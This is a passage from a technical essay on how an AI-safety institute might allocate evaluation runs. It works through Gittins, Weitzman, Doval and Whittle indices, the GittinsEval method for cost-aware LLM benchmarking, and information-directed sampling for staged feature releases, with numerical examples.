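The institute also needs correlations between net benefits rather than between scores. A more capable model may make both a malware filter and a fraud filter more useful, but the net benefits also depend on the number of attackers and the number of legitimate users each filter turns away. Two tests may also produce related results because they share an error, such as a weak set of tools that hides the model's abilities in both, and then their agreement is not evidence of whether the net benefits are related.

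### When the correlation is wrong

Suppose the institute has only two questions, about the malware filter and a biology filter, both with the running example's prior. A malware run is automated and has an error of $10 million, while a biology run has an error of $40 million. The institute assumes from a few earlier models that the two net benefits have a correlation of 0.95, but they are unrelated.

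The knowledge gradient then assigns all 16 runs to malware, whatever the results. Under the institute's model, the change in the biology estimate after the first malware run has a standard deviation of $6.7 million, compared with $2.4 million after a direct biology run. Malware runs keep this advantage through the sixteenth. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the best fixed plan under the same assumption also includes no biology runs.

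The institute expects this plan to be worth $1.41 million, but on average it loses about $628,000 compared with doing no testing. The malware decision gains $762,000 on average. However, when the malware results are good enough, which happens 13.9% of the time, the institute also adds the biology filter. The malware results contain no information about that filter, so its expected net benefit is still minus $10 million. Averaged over all outcomes, these mistakes cost $1.39 million. If the institute had known that the questions were unrelated, it would have given seven runs to malware and nine to biology, for an expected gain of $801,000.

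The evaluator can't detect the mistake from the malware results, since they are equally likely under any correlation. Even thorough testing of both filters would reveal only one pair of net benefits, which is little evidence about a correlation. Better estimates have to come from other models or from knowledge of what causes the harms. A bad prior can still mislead the method, despite the proof that it eventually finds the right answer. Frazier and colleagues note that if the evaluator believes two candidates are perfectly correlated, the method may never test one of them and instead learn about it entirely from the other.

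The institute can reduce the damage by accounting for its uncertainty about the correlation. If it considered correlations of 0.95 and zero equally likely, a malware result would move its biology estimate only half as far as before. It would then add the biology filter based on the malware evidence alone 1.5% of the time, instead of 13.9%.

Alternatively, the institute could ignore correlation and judge each filter only by its own runs. The plan with seven malware runs and nine biology runs would then gain $801,000 on average, whatever the true correlation. Skipping the biology runs and relying on the assumed correlation of 0.95 does better only if the true correlation is above about two-thirds.

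## The Gittins index: scoring each candidate separately

An evaluator has to consider correlated candidates together, but can sometimes score independent ones separately. The score, called an index, depends only on the candidate's own prior, results and costs, and the evaluator tests the candidate with the highest index. This policy is optimal for one family of problems.

### Weitzman's search problem

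The simplest problem in the family comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). A searcher can examine several projects in any order and then adopt one. Examining a project has a known cost and reveals its payoff exactly. The searcher can stop at any time and receives the adopted project's payoff minus the cost of every examination. Economists now call this problem Pandora's box, because each project is like a closed box with a prize inside.

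In Weitzman's example, a research department is considering two technologies for making the same product, so it will use only one. The safe project costs 15 to develop and pays 100 or 55 with equal probability. The risky project costs 20 and pays 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The safe project has an expected net value of 62.5, compared with 28 for the risky one.

Suppose the department already had a sure payoff of z. Developing a project would then be worthwhile only if the expected improvement on z exceeded the cost. The project's index is the value of z at which the two are equal:

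E[max(v − z, 0)] = c,

where v is the payoff and c the cost. For the safe project, 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, so the index is 70. For the risky project, 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, so the index is 140. Weitzman's rule is to examine projects in descending order of their indices, and to stop when the best payoff found so far exceeds every remaining index.

The department should therefore start with the risky project. If it pays 240, the department stops and saves the cost of the safe project. If it pays nothing, the department develops the safe project. The expected value of this plan is −20 + 0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78. If the department starts with the safe project, it will then try the risky one whatever the safe one pays, because even a payoff of 100 is below 140. It therefore always pays both costs, and the expected value is 75.

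The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a short proof that Weitzman's rule is optimal. By the definition of the index, the cost of examining a project equals the average amount by which its payoff exceeds its index. At best, the searcher recovers this excess every time it occurs, by adopting any project whose payoff turns out to be above its index. So no policy can earn more on average than the searcher could if examining were free but each project paid only the smaller of its payoff and its index. Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. In the example, the safe project would then pay 70 or 55, the risky one would pay 140 or nothing, and the better of the two would average 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

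### Repeated tests with discounting

One test seldom settles an AI risk question. The statistician John Gittins found an index for candidates that an evaluator can test repeatedly, when each test has its own payoff and later payoffs count for less. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats an anecdote about a well-known researcher who heard of the solution and objected that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

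An institute might face this version when it looks for flaws that a developer will fix immediately. Each run of an attack method then pays 1 if it finds a flaw and 0 if not, and a flaw found one run later is worth a fraction γ as much. Write rₜ for the payoff of run t of a method, starting from t = 0. The Gittins index of the method is

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

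where τ is a stopping rule that allows at least one run. This is the highest average payoff per run that the institute can get from the method by choosing well when to abandon it, with later runs discounted. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) also describes the index as a break-even charge, the price at which someone would be indifferent between quitting and continuing to play.

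Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new attack method finds a flaw on every run and a 70% chance that it never finds one, and γ is 0.9. The best stopping rule is to abandon the method if the first run fails. The expected discounted payoff is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the expected discounted number of runs is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so the index is 3/3.7, or 0.81. The institute should therefore try the new method before an old one that finds a flaw on 80% of runs. If γ were 0.5, the index would be only 0.46, because the institute would have less time to benefit from a success.

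Richard Weber found a proof that following the index is optimal, and it needs almost no algebra. In the proof, the owner of each method charges the institute a fee per run, initially equal to the method's index. Whenever the index falls below the fee, the owner lowers the fee to match, and never raises it. The institute cannot expect a profit under these fees, so for every policy the expected total discounted payoff is at most the expected total discounted fees. Each method's sequence of fees depends only on that method's results, not on when the runs happen. Because the fees never rise and earlier fees are discounted less, their total is largest if the institute always runs the method with the highest current fee. An institute that follows the index does this, and it breaks even on average because it leaves a method only when that method's index has fallen to the fee. Its expected payoff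 therefore equals the largest possible expected total of fees, which no other policy's payoff can exceed.

The reduction saves a lot of computing. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) estimates that pass-or-fail trials require about ½(T − 1)(T − 2) calculations, where T is the number of patients considered. For T = 750, that is about 280,000 calculations, whereas four treatments considered jointly could have more than 10¹⁸ different combined records of successes and failures.

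### What one-step allocation leaves out

One-step allocation would begin with the safe project in Weitzman's example, because its expected net payoff is 62.5 and the other project's is 28. This ignores the chance that the other project would pay 240 and make testing the safe one unnecessary. The loss is only 3 out of 78 in this example, but Scully and Terenin cite others in which it is arbitrarily large.

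With repeated tests, one-step allocation and KG(*) leave out the option to stop early after bad results. KG(*) scores the malware filter at $15,700 a run. Suppose the institute does eight runs, then eight more only if the posterior mean is within $6.5 million of zero. This plan is worth about $242,000 and uses 10.2 runs on average, or about $23,800 a run. The institute should therefore be willing to start testing at a price per run about 50% higher than the KG(*) score. A Gittins-style calculation covers every stopping rule, including those that check after each run, so its break-even price is at least this high.

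### GittinsEval

In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao use the index to choose among language-model configurations, each a model with a particular prompt and settings. Their method, GittinsEval, aims for a high average benchmark score minus the cost of testing. Its general version gives every configuration an independent normal prior with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The method usually tests eight questions at a time. It assumes the largest possible error for a batch of that size, a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the first batch typically moves the estimate by about 15 points.

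Let s be the posterior mean after n batches, c the cost of a batch, H the number of batches in the whole benchmark, and α a sure payoff available elsewhere. When the benchmark is finished, the evaluator takes the larger of s and α. Before that, the evaluator either takes α or pays for another batch:

V_H(s; α) = max{s, α}

Vₙ(s; α) = max{α, −c + E[Vₙ₊₁(s′; α)]},

where s′ is the posterior mean after the next batch. The index is the smallest α at which the evaluator would stop testing. With one batch left, this is Weitzman's index for a normally distributed payoff. With more left, the computer works backwards from the last batch, so the index includes the value of every later opportunity to give up on the configuration.

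Such indices are generally hard to compute when the estimate can take any value. GittinsEval avoids most of this computation because adding the same amount to s and α adds that amount to every value in the recursion. The index is therefore s plus an adjustment that depends on the number of batches done, the cost and the noise, but not on s. A computer can tabulate the adjustments before testing begins and look them up during testing.

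Xie and colleagues tested the method by replaying stored answers. GSM8K (school mathematics) had 122 configurations and PIQA (physical common sense) had 103, with 1,000 questions each. AlpacaEval had 152 models. The largest test used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and combined 15 models with 100 prompt templates to make 1,500 configurations per subject. In some experiments every answer had the same price, while others used each model's published price.

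GittinsEval often recommended a configuration almost as good as the best one after spending 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. On GSM8K, when all answers cost the same, that is 1,220 to 2,440 answers, or an average of 10 to 20 per configuration. Its stopping rule typically ended testing at 1% to 10% of the full cost. At low budgets, GittinsEval generally matched or beat UCB-E and similar methods. An adaptation of Thompson sampling, which picks configurations at random according to their chance of being best, did about as well on GSM8K and PIQA when all answers cost the same. On MMLU subjects with few questions, two Bayesian optimisation methods sometimes found better configurations than GittinsEval did.

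These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The stronger of its two versions used a prior chosen from average scores in the same data it was tested on, which an evaluator would not have for a new benchmark. Xie and colleagues also used these benchmarks to help choose the batch sizes and the exchange rate between cost and accuracy.

The proof that GittinsEval's testing and stopping rules are optimal assumes normal errors and independent configurations. It also assumes that the evaluator must finish the whole benchmark for a configuration before recommending it. Under this requirement, the only thing the evaluator can do with an unfinished configuration is test it further. If the evaluator could also recommend it unfinished, the choice between testing and recommending would depend on the other configurations. Further testing of the leader is useful when a rival is close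 behind, but not when all the rivals are far worse. An index calculated from one configuration alone can't account for this.

Meeting this requirement can be expensive. At the exchange rate used in the experiments, with a price of one unit per answer, 1,000 answers offset a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. GittinsEval therefore also gives a recommendation after every batch, choosing the configuration with the highest posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises configurations that look good after only a few questions. Xie and colleagues prove bounds on the error of this practical rule, but they do not prove that it is optimal. The full requirement would suit an institute whose regulator demands a complete evaluation of any model before approving it.

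### Independent candidates

AI risk questions are rarely independent, since general capability affects many of them. The index can then badly undervalue a test that is useful mainly for what it reveals about other candidates. Suppose exactly one of ten filters works, with a payoff of 100, and testing a filter costs 5. Each filter starts with an index of 50. A study of attackers' methods, which also costs 5, would reveal which filter works but has no payoff itself, so its index is −5. An evaluator who follows the indices tests the filters one by one, which takes 5.5 tests and nets 72.5 on average. Doing the study first and then testing only the right filter nets 90.

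The usual approximation is to recalculate every index after each result. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) describes one version that updates on the exact result and another that updates only on whether the result was good enough to stop. In the example, recalculation raises the remaining filters' indices after each failure but still never selects the study. Scully and Terenin explain that such indices account for correlations with past results but not for what the next result will reveal about other candidates. They still report that the approach matched or beat most alternatives in tests of Bayesian optimisation, where nearby candidates have similar values. The correlated knowledge gradient has the opposite weakness, because it includes what the next run reveals about every candidate but leaves out later runs.

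GittinsEval did well on MMLU even though it did not account for many of the configurations sharing a model. The configurations all answered the same kind of question at similar prices, so no test was much more informative than another about the rest. An institute choosing between a broad capability test and a narrow test of one filter has less reason to expect the index to work.

### Candidates that stay unchanged while untested

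The index also assumes that a candidate will be just as good to test later. This assumption can fail because developers update models, attackers learn new techniques, and an institute's early access can expire. Suppose the research department can develop the safe project only if it starts now. The risky project still has the higher index, but starting with it is now worth 28, while starting with the safe project is still worth 75. The Whittle index extends the Gittins index to candidates that change while they wait, but it usually isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

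A fixed budget also violates the assumption. In the running example, an untested question is worth up to $15,700 a run in a fixed study when the institute has 16 runs left, but only $4,900 when it has four. Its value falls because testing the other questions has used up runs that could have gone to it. An institute can approximate a budget by setting a price per run and testing only questions whose break-even price is higher. If this would use too many runs on average, the institute raises the price.

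Candidates that can appear at any time, such as new models and newly discovered risks, cause a similar problem. Scully and Terenin note that index policies remain optimal in some scheduling problems where new jobs arrive at random at a constant rate, so that the time since the last arrival doesn't help predict the next one. AI releases don't arrive this way, because competitors respond to each other and developers announce some models in advance.

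Discounting does not violate the assumption, since it reduces the value of every candidate at the same rate.

### One test at a time

AI evaluations often run in parallel, because a cyberattack test and a biology test may need different staff and each may take days. The evaluator then has to choose the second test before seeing the result of the first. If the research department develops both projects at once, it pays both costs and expects 75 after costs, compared with 78 if it develops them one at a time. It should develop both at once only if finishing one round earlier is worth more than 3.

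A natural approximation is to run the two or three tests with the highest indices. Scully and Terenin cite research that bounds the loss from similar rules, including for queues with several servers. Alternatively, the evaluator can run a batch of tests on the same candidate, as GittinsEval does. The proof then still holds for policies that make decisions only between batches. The batches should be small enough that the evaluator would rarely want to stop partway through one.

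### A single final choice

In Weitzman's problem, the searcher adopts only one project, so a good result for one reduces the value of testing the others. The institute's four decisions are separate, so a good result for one doesn't have this effect. If the research department could use both technologies, it would develop both in either order and expect 62.5 + 28 = 90.5. Stopping after a payoff of 240, as Weitzman's rule requires, would lose the value of the safe project. In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber also point out that the rule does not address payoffs that depend on all the prizes found.

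When decisions are separate and each run has a fixed price, the institute can decide when to start and stop testing each question as if the others did not exist. It needs to rank the questions only when they share a limited budget. It can then use break-even prices as approximate scores, or the knapsack method if it has to fix its plan in advance.

The guarantee also holds in some intermediate cases. A developer that must choose exactly two of five filters can still follow the Gittins index if the filters' benefits add up, there is no discounting, and it fully tests every filter it chooses. Scully and Terenin explain that the same holds for any constraint under which picking the best available item at each step would be optimal if all the values were known. If picking items this way is only approximately optimal with known values, replacing the values with indices preserves the approximation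 guarantee. But if the filters block many of the same attacks, their benefits don't add up, and the developer can't assume that the guarantee holds.

### Choosing a candidate without testing it

Developers can deploy a filter that nobody has tested, which Weitzman's rules forbid. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies search with this option. She gives each candidate a second number, the backup value, which is the sure alternative at which the searcher is indifferent between testing the candidate and taking it untested:

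E[max(x − v, 0)] = c,

where x is the backup value. The left side is the benefit of discovering that the candidate is worse than the alternative, in time to reject it.

For the safe project, 0.5 × (x − 55) = 15, which gives x = 85. This is above the project's index of 70, so testing it is never worth the cost. The department should test the risky project and, if it fails, adopt the safe one untested. This raises the expected value from 78 to 90.

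If the safe project could do serious harm, with a low payoff of −100 instead of 55, its index would still be 70, because a searcher who tests first can decline a bad result. Its backup value would fall to −70, so the department would adopt it untested only if the alternative were even worse. Ranking candidates by Weitzman's index alone therefore does not show which ones are dangerous to deploy untested.

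The option to choose a candidate without testing it can also change the order of testing. In Doval's example, a student must choose a school and can pay 0.25 to visit one first. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and has an index of 4. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability and has an index of 2.5. If the student has to visit a school before choosing it, it is best to visit A first. If the student can choose a school unseen, it is better to visit B first and choose A unseen if B is worth 0. This gives an expected value of 2.625, compared with 2.5625 for visiting A first.

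Adding a school C with an index of 5 makes a fixed ranking impossible. The student should visit C first and stop if it is worth 10. The student should visit A next if C is worth 1.5, but B next if C is worth 0. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on the result for C, although the three schools are independent.

Finding the best policy with this option is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method for many candidates. Weitzman's rule becomes optimal again once the best result found so far is at least as high as every remaining backup value. Doval also proves that Weitzman's order of testing is optimal when all tests cost the same and the candidates have the same average payoff but can be ranked so that each is a noisier version of the next. In that case, the searcher takes a candidate untested only if it is the last one left. For other cases, Scully and Terenin describe algorithms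 that get as close to the best value as the evaluator wants, given more computing time. These algorithms use Weitzman's rule for the last part of the search.

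## Information-directed sampling: weighing losses against learning

Some evidence becomes available only when people use a system. A developer can test a malware filter in a secure environment, but will learn how real attackers respond only after release. Developers therefore often release a product in stages, starting with a small group of users. Each stage produces immediate gains or losses as well as information, so a score that counts only the improvement in a later decision omits those gains and losses.

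The usual measure of success here is regret, the total amount by which the developer's payoffs fall short of what the best action would have earned in every period. Write a* for the best action, aₜ for the action taken in period t, and Rₜ(a) for the payoff of action a in that period. Regret over T periods is then

Regret(T) = [R₁(a*) − R₁(a₁)] + … + [R_T(a*) − R_T(a_T)].

The developer doesn't know a*, so the aim is to keep regret small on average over the prior. Regret grows when an experiment causes large losses and when the developer uses the wrong filter for a long time.

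### Thompson sampling and the action it never takes

Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. If a filter has a 30% chance of being best, Thompson sampling uses it 30% of the time. Optimistic methods such as UCB-E instead take the action with the highest plausible payoff. Both approaches keep trying actions that might be best and soon drop those that are clearly worse.

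They also ignore any action that is certain not to be the best, however much it would reveal. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of an action that never has the highest payoff but whose result identifies the action that does. A dedicated evaluation is such an action, since it has no value in use.

Suppose again that exactly one of ten equally promising filters works. Each week, the developer can release the system with one filter, which earns $1 million if the filter works and nothing if it doesn't. Or it can keep the system offline, earn nothing, and run an evaluation that identifies the working filter. Thompson sampling and optimistic methods never run the evaluation. They try the filters one by one, and on average 4.5 fail before one works, for a regret of $4.5 million. Running the evaluation first reduces the regret to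 $1 million.

### The information ratio

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, compares each action's expected immediate loss with the information it is expected to provide about which action is best. It measures uncertainty about the best action by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each action's probability of being best. If N actions are equally likely to be best, the entropy is ln N. An action's information gain, g, is the expected reduction in this entropy, also called the mutual information between the action's result and the identity of the best action.

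Let Δ be an action's expected regret in the current period. The developer may choose at random among actions, with probabilities π, and then Δ(π) and g(π) are the averages over that choice. Information-directed sampling picks the probabilities that minimise the information ratio,

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)²/g(π).

With ten filters, the entropy starts at ln 10, or 2.30. Releasing with one of them has an expected regret of 0.9 (in millions of dollars) and an information gain of 0.33, so its ratio is 2.5. The evaluation has a regret of 1 and removes all 2.30 of the entropy, so its ratio is 0.43. No mixture has a lower ratio, so the method runs the evaluation first. With only two or three filters it would release immediately, which is reasonable because trying them in turn would cost no more than the evaluation.

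Information-directed sampling still looks only one step ahead. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an action that reveals the best option only after being taken twice, so its first use has an information gain of zero. If evaluating the ten filters took two weeks and gave no result until the end of the second, the method would never start the evaluation, and the developer would lose $4.5 million on average instead of $2 million. The developer can treat the two weeks as a single action, but the method then starts the evaluation in the first week only 49% of the time, although starting at once is better.

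### A staged release

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new feature is harmful. A full release earns $1 million a week if the feature is safe and loses $20 million a week if it is harmful. A week of full release always reveals whether the feature is harmful. A pilot with 1% of users has 1% of these gains and losses. If the feature is harmful, a week of the pilot has a 50% chance of revealing that, and the pilot never flags a safe feature as harmful. The developer can also hold the feature back, and will do so permanently once it proves harmful.

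| Weeks of pilot without a problem | Chance that the feature is harmful | Information ratio of the pilot | Information ratio of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 11% | 5.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 6% | 9.7 | 6.2 |

Information-directed sampling runs the pilot for two weeks and then releases the feature fully, unless the pilot has exposed a problem. Its total expected regret is $2.6 million, compared with $4 million for an immediate full release. A pilot of one or three weeks would do worse. Thompson sampling never runs the pilot, because a developer with full knowledge would want either a full release or none. It releases the feature to everyone in the first week with 80% probability.

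In the third week, the full release is still expected to lose about $235,000. The release is worthwhile because a safe feature will keep earning for many weeks. If the product had only one week left, the developer should hold the feature back, but the basic method doesn't account for the remaining time.

### Why two actions are enough

The method settles on one action in these examples, but sometimes it has to randomise. Suppose the existing filter is known to stop half of all attacks, while there is a 20% chance that a new one stops three quarters and an 80% chance that it stops one quarter. We learn nothing from using the existing filter. A single success for the new filter raises the probability that it is better from 20% to 43%, which is not enough to justify switching. The knowledge gradient is therefore zero, and one-step allocation keeps the existing filter forever. Any rule that depends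 only on current beliefs and picks the existing filter without randomising also keeps it forever, because those beliefs never change.

Information-directed sampling tries the new filter with a probability of one third. If the filter fails to stop the first attack, the probability falls to 9%, and if it succeeds, the method is certain to use it again. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies problems of this kind and finds that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods, the slowest growth that theory allows. The paper also replaces the square in the ratio with an adjustable power, which lets the user favour immediate payoff or learning.

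The developer never has to mix more than two actions, however many are available. Each action can be plotted as a point on a graph, with expected regret on the horizontal axis and information gain on the vertical axis. A random choice among actions lies at the weighted average of their points, so the possible mixtures fill a polygon with actions at its corners. For a given regret, more information lowers the ratio, so the best mixture lies on one of the polygon's upper edges and needs only the two actions at that edge's ends. A computer can therefore find the best mixture by checking the actions in pairs, as *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) still does in a recent extension of the method.

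### The regret bound

Russo and Van Roy prove that for any policy

expected Regret(T) ≤ √(Ψ̄ H T),

where H is the entropy of the best action at the start and Ψ̄ is the average information ratio over the T periods. The proof is short. By the definition of the ratio, the regret in each period is √Ψ × √g. The information gains can't add up to more than H on average, because there is no more uncertainty to remove. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, then gives the bound.

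For the ten filters, the ratio is 0.43 in the first week and zero afterwards, and the bound is exactly the $1 million that the evaluation costs. Without calculating the ratios, the developer would have to use a general limit. If payoffs vary by at most one unit, the method's ratio never exceeds half the number of actions. This guarantees only that regret over a year will be below about $26 million. The limit is lower when taking one action gives information about others. If every payoff is a weighted sum of the same d unknown quantities, the ratio is at most d/2 however many actions there are.

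These general limits come from *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) and also hold for Thompson sampling, so they don't show that information-directed sampling is better. The evidence that it is better comes from examples and simulations. In a simulation with ten unrelated actions, pass-or-fail results and 1,000 periods, Russo and Van Roy report an average regret of 18 for information-directed sampling, 28 for Thompson sampling and 51 for the knowledge gradient. KG(*), which looks further ahead than the knowledge gradient, did about as well as information-directed sampling, with an average regret of 18.4.

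### Learning which action is best and learning what matters

The information gain does not depend on how much better the best action is than the alternatives. Suppose a developer is about to release a system with filter A or filter B. One filter is better by $10,000, and each is equally likely to be the better one. There is also a 2% chance that attackers have a technique that defeats both. In that case, a release would lose $5 million, so the best action would be to hold the system back. Otherwise, a release would earn about $1 million.

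A test that compares the two filters has an information gain of 0.68, because it nearly settles which of the three actions is best. It is worth about $5,000. A test for the attack technique has a gain of 0.10 but is worth $100,000, since it would prevent a $5 million loss in 2% of cases. If the tests cost the same, information-directed sampling selects the filter comparison. An evaluator with time for one test should choose by value of information instead and run the attack technique test.

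Information-directed sampling avoids the worse mistake of seeking information about everything. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display its whole range, so each customer finds their favourite product. A method that gives weight to all information about customers would withhold favourites to learn their second and third choices, even though knowing these could never improve the display.

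One remedy for the filter problem is to look for a satisfactory action instead of the best one. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers a large set of options whose payoffs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where one trial reveals an option's payoff exactly. With 1,000 options, finding the best with certainty takes about 1,000 trials, but finding one that pays at least 0.95 takes 20 on average. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps trying new options because a better one probably exists. If the options are unlimited and each period counts 1% less than the one before, its expected regret is 50, compared with at most 10 for a version that looks for a satisfactory option.

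If the developer counts filters A and B as equally satisfactory, the comparison test has no information gain and the test for the attack technique comes first. But if the filters differed by slightly more than the developer was willing to ignore, the comparison would come first again. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) avoids this sharp cutoff with a version of information-directed sampling that chooses its own target. It weighs the information needed to find an action against how far that action is expected to fall short of the best. The user sets only the relative weight of the two.

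### Reversible and irreversible losses

Information-directed sampling suits AI risks where each stage of a release exposes few people and the developer can undo the harm. Examples are a filter that turns away legitimate users and fraud that a bank can refund. The harm also has to show up quickly. If misuse takes months to come to light, two weeks without incidents in a pilot are weak evidence that a full release is safe.

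A limited search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that applies information-directed sampling to AI evaluation. The closest was *Which LLM to pick?*, which presents a method for deciding whether to pay for a reference answer to each new prompt. Payment is more likely when the candidate models' answers differ and when the entropy of the best model is high. Using the model selected this way reduced regret by a factor of up to 2.51 compared with other methods. However, the method doesn't minimise the information ratio.

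For severe risks, the main problem is that a method can have low average regret and still allow a disaster. The general bound grows in proportion to the range of possible payoffs, so adding a possible loss of $10 billion to a problem with a range of $1 million makes the bound about 10,000 times weaker. A method can also have lower average regret than another but higher regret in its worst trials. In another of Russo and Van Roy's simulations, with normally distributed payoffs, a variant of their method had an average regret of 58, compared with 69 for Thompson sampling. But in the worst 5% of trials, the variant's regret was above 158, while Thompson sampling's was above 127.

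Low average regret is the wrong aim when a loss is permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try every possible behaviour. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first week, and the risk in week t is 1%/√t. The average weekly risk tends to zero, which would count as success by the usual standard for regret. But the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 12% after one year and 36% after ten, and it approaches certainty.

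Plaut and colleagues instead maximise the product of each period's chance of avoiding catastrophe, and let the algorithm ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that in this setting total regret must shrink towards zero as the planned number of periods, T, grows, whereas the bound for information-directed sampling lets it grow with √T.

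A developer can also limit harm directly. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023), which concerns companies' releases of new software features, sets one budget for harm across all stages of a release and adjusts each stage to the results so far. In its simulation, a method based on Thompson sampling used up this budget at a rate that depended unpredictably on the method's settings. An AI developer could use dedicated evaluations to rule out any stage with too high a chance of irreversible harm, and apply information-directed sampling only to the remaining stages.

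## The Whittle index: when to test again what changes over time

Last spring's study of a malware filter may be weak evidence of how well the filter works today, because AI models and attackers have changed since then. An institute that monitors several risks therefore has to decide which new tests to run and when to repeat old ones.

Operations researchers call this a restless bandit problem. In each period the institute can test m of its n candidates, and every candidate can change even when the institute doesn't test it. Peter Whittle introduced the problem in 1988. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, lists Whittle's examples, which include aircraft tracking enemy submarines that keep moving while the aircraft watch other ones.

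The Gittins index is optimal only if candidates don't change while they wait. If they do change, the order of testing affects the size of the fees in Weber's proof as well as their timing, and the proof no longer works. An index then also has to account for how a candidate changes while the institute isn't testing it, which the Gittins index doesn't do.

Finding the best policy exactly is impractical for all but small problems. With 20 questions that can each be in ten states, there are 10²⁰ combinations to plan for. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* (1999) that the restless bandit problem is complete for polynomial space, so it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Niño-Mora adds that the problem is this hard even if every candidate's changes are perfectly predictable.

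### A price on testing

Whittle's solution begins by letting the institute average m tests per period over the long run, instead of requiring exactly m in every period. Any schedule that meets the strict limit also meets this looser limit, so the best payoff under the looser limit is at least as high as under the strict one.

The loose limit is easier to handle because the institute can enforce it with a price. Suppose it can buy as many tests as it likes at a price of λ each. Candidates then no longer compete for a limited number of tests, so the institute can plan for each one separately. It adjusts λ until it would buy m tests per period on average.

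For a single candidate, let x be its current state, such as the institute's latest estimate and how uncertain that estimate is. Write r₀(x) for the payoff this period if the institute leaves the candidate alone and r₁(x) for the payoff if it tests. The best plan satisfies

g + h(x) = max{ r₀(x) + E₀[h(x′)], r₁(x) − λ + E₁[h(x′)] }.

Here g is the average payoff per period, h(x) measures how much better or worse than average it is to be in state x, and x′ is the next state. E₀ and E₁ are averages over x′ without and with a test. The Whittle index of state x is the value of λ at which testing and not testing are equally good. Whittle proposed testing the m candidates with the highest indices in each period. If a candidate's state changes only when it is tested, its Whittle index is the same as its Gittins index.

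### When the index does not exist

The index is well defined only if raising the price λ never makes the institute want to test a candidate that it would have left untested at a lower price. Whittle called a candidate that meets this condition indexable. Formally, as λ rises, the set of states in which it is best not to test must grow from no states to all of them, without losing any along the way.

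This can fail when skipping a test creates more work later. Suppose a routine check of a filter takes one week of a team's time and puts the filter out of action, which costs $20,000. If the team skips the check, a fault develops that takes three weeks to repair, and ignoring the fault would cost far more than repairing it. When a week of the team's time costs $5,000, the check costs $25,000 and skipping it costs $15,000, so the team should skip it. At $15,000 a week, the check costs $35,000 and skipping it costs $45,000, so the team should do the check. Because a higher price for the team's time makes the check worthwhile, this filter has no break-even price below which the team should check and above which it should skip.

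Niño-Mora describes a manufacturing scheduling problem in which customers wait for out-of-stock goods. Two researchers argued that it is not indexable, although Niño-Mora later showed that a version of it is indexable under a broader definition. Whittle knew of no simple conditions that guarantee indexability, and Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, still called the question "somewhat mysterious". In many applications, researchers have assumed part of what they needed to prove.

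Once a candidate is known to be indexable, its index is easy to compute. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits and an O(K^3) algorithm* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2020) gives a method that takes about K³ steps for a candidate with K states, or about a million steps for a hundred states.

### Large populations

Whittle expected his rule to be nearly optimal when there are many candidates. With a thousand independent candidates, random changes mostly cancel out, so the number whose index exceeds a given threshold hardly varies from one period to the next. A limit on the number of tests that holds on average therefore nearly holds in every period.

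Weber and Weiss (1990) proved a version of this in *On an index policy for restless bandits*. They showed that as m and n grow with m/n fixed, the best achievable payoff per candidate approaches the payoff under the loose limit. The index rule's payoff also approaches it if the proportions of candidates in each state settle to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

Without this condition, the rule can be suboptimal. In Weber's example, each candidate has four states and the decision maker can act on 83.5% of candidates at a time. The proportions of candidates in each state cycle instead of settling, and the index rule earns 9.9993 per candidate instead of 10. Weber and Weiss found in numerical work that such cases are extremely rare and the losses tiny.

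The theorem gives no guarantee for an institute with four risk questions, where one unexpected change can make half of them urgent at once. Evidence that the rule works for small numbers of questions comes mostly from simulations.

### Two filters that change at different speeds

Suppose the institute has just studied the malware filter and a fraud filter. Each study had 16 runs, so its error has a variance of 100 (in squared millions of dollars). This cut the variance of the institute's estimate for each filter from 100 to 50. Both estimates are now minus $10 million, so the institute leaves both filters out.

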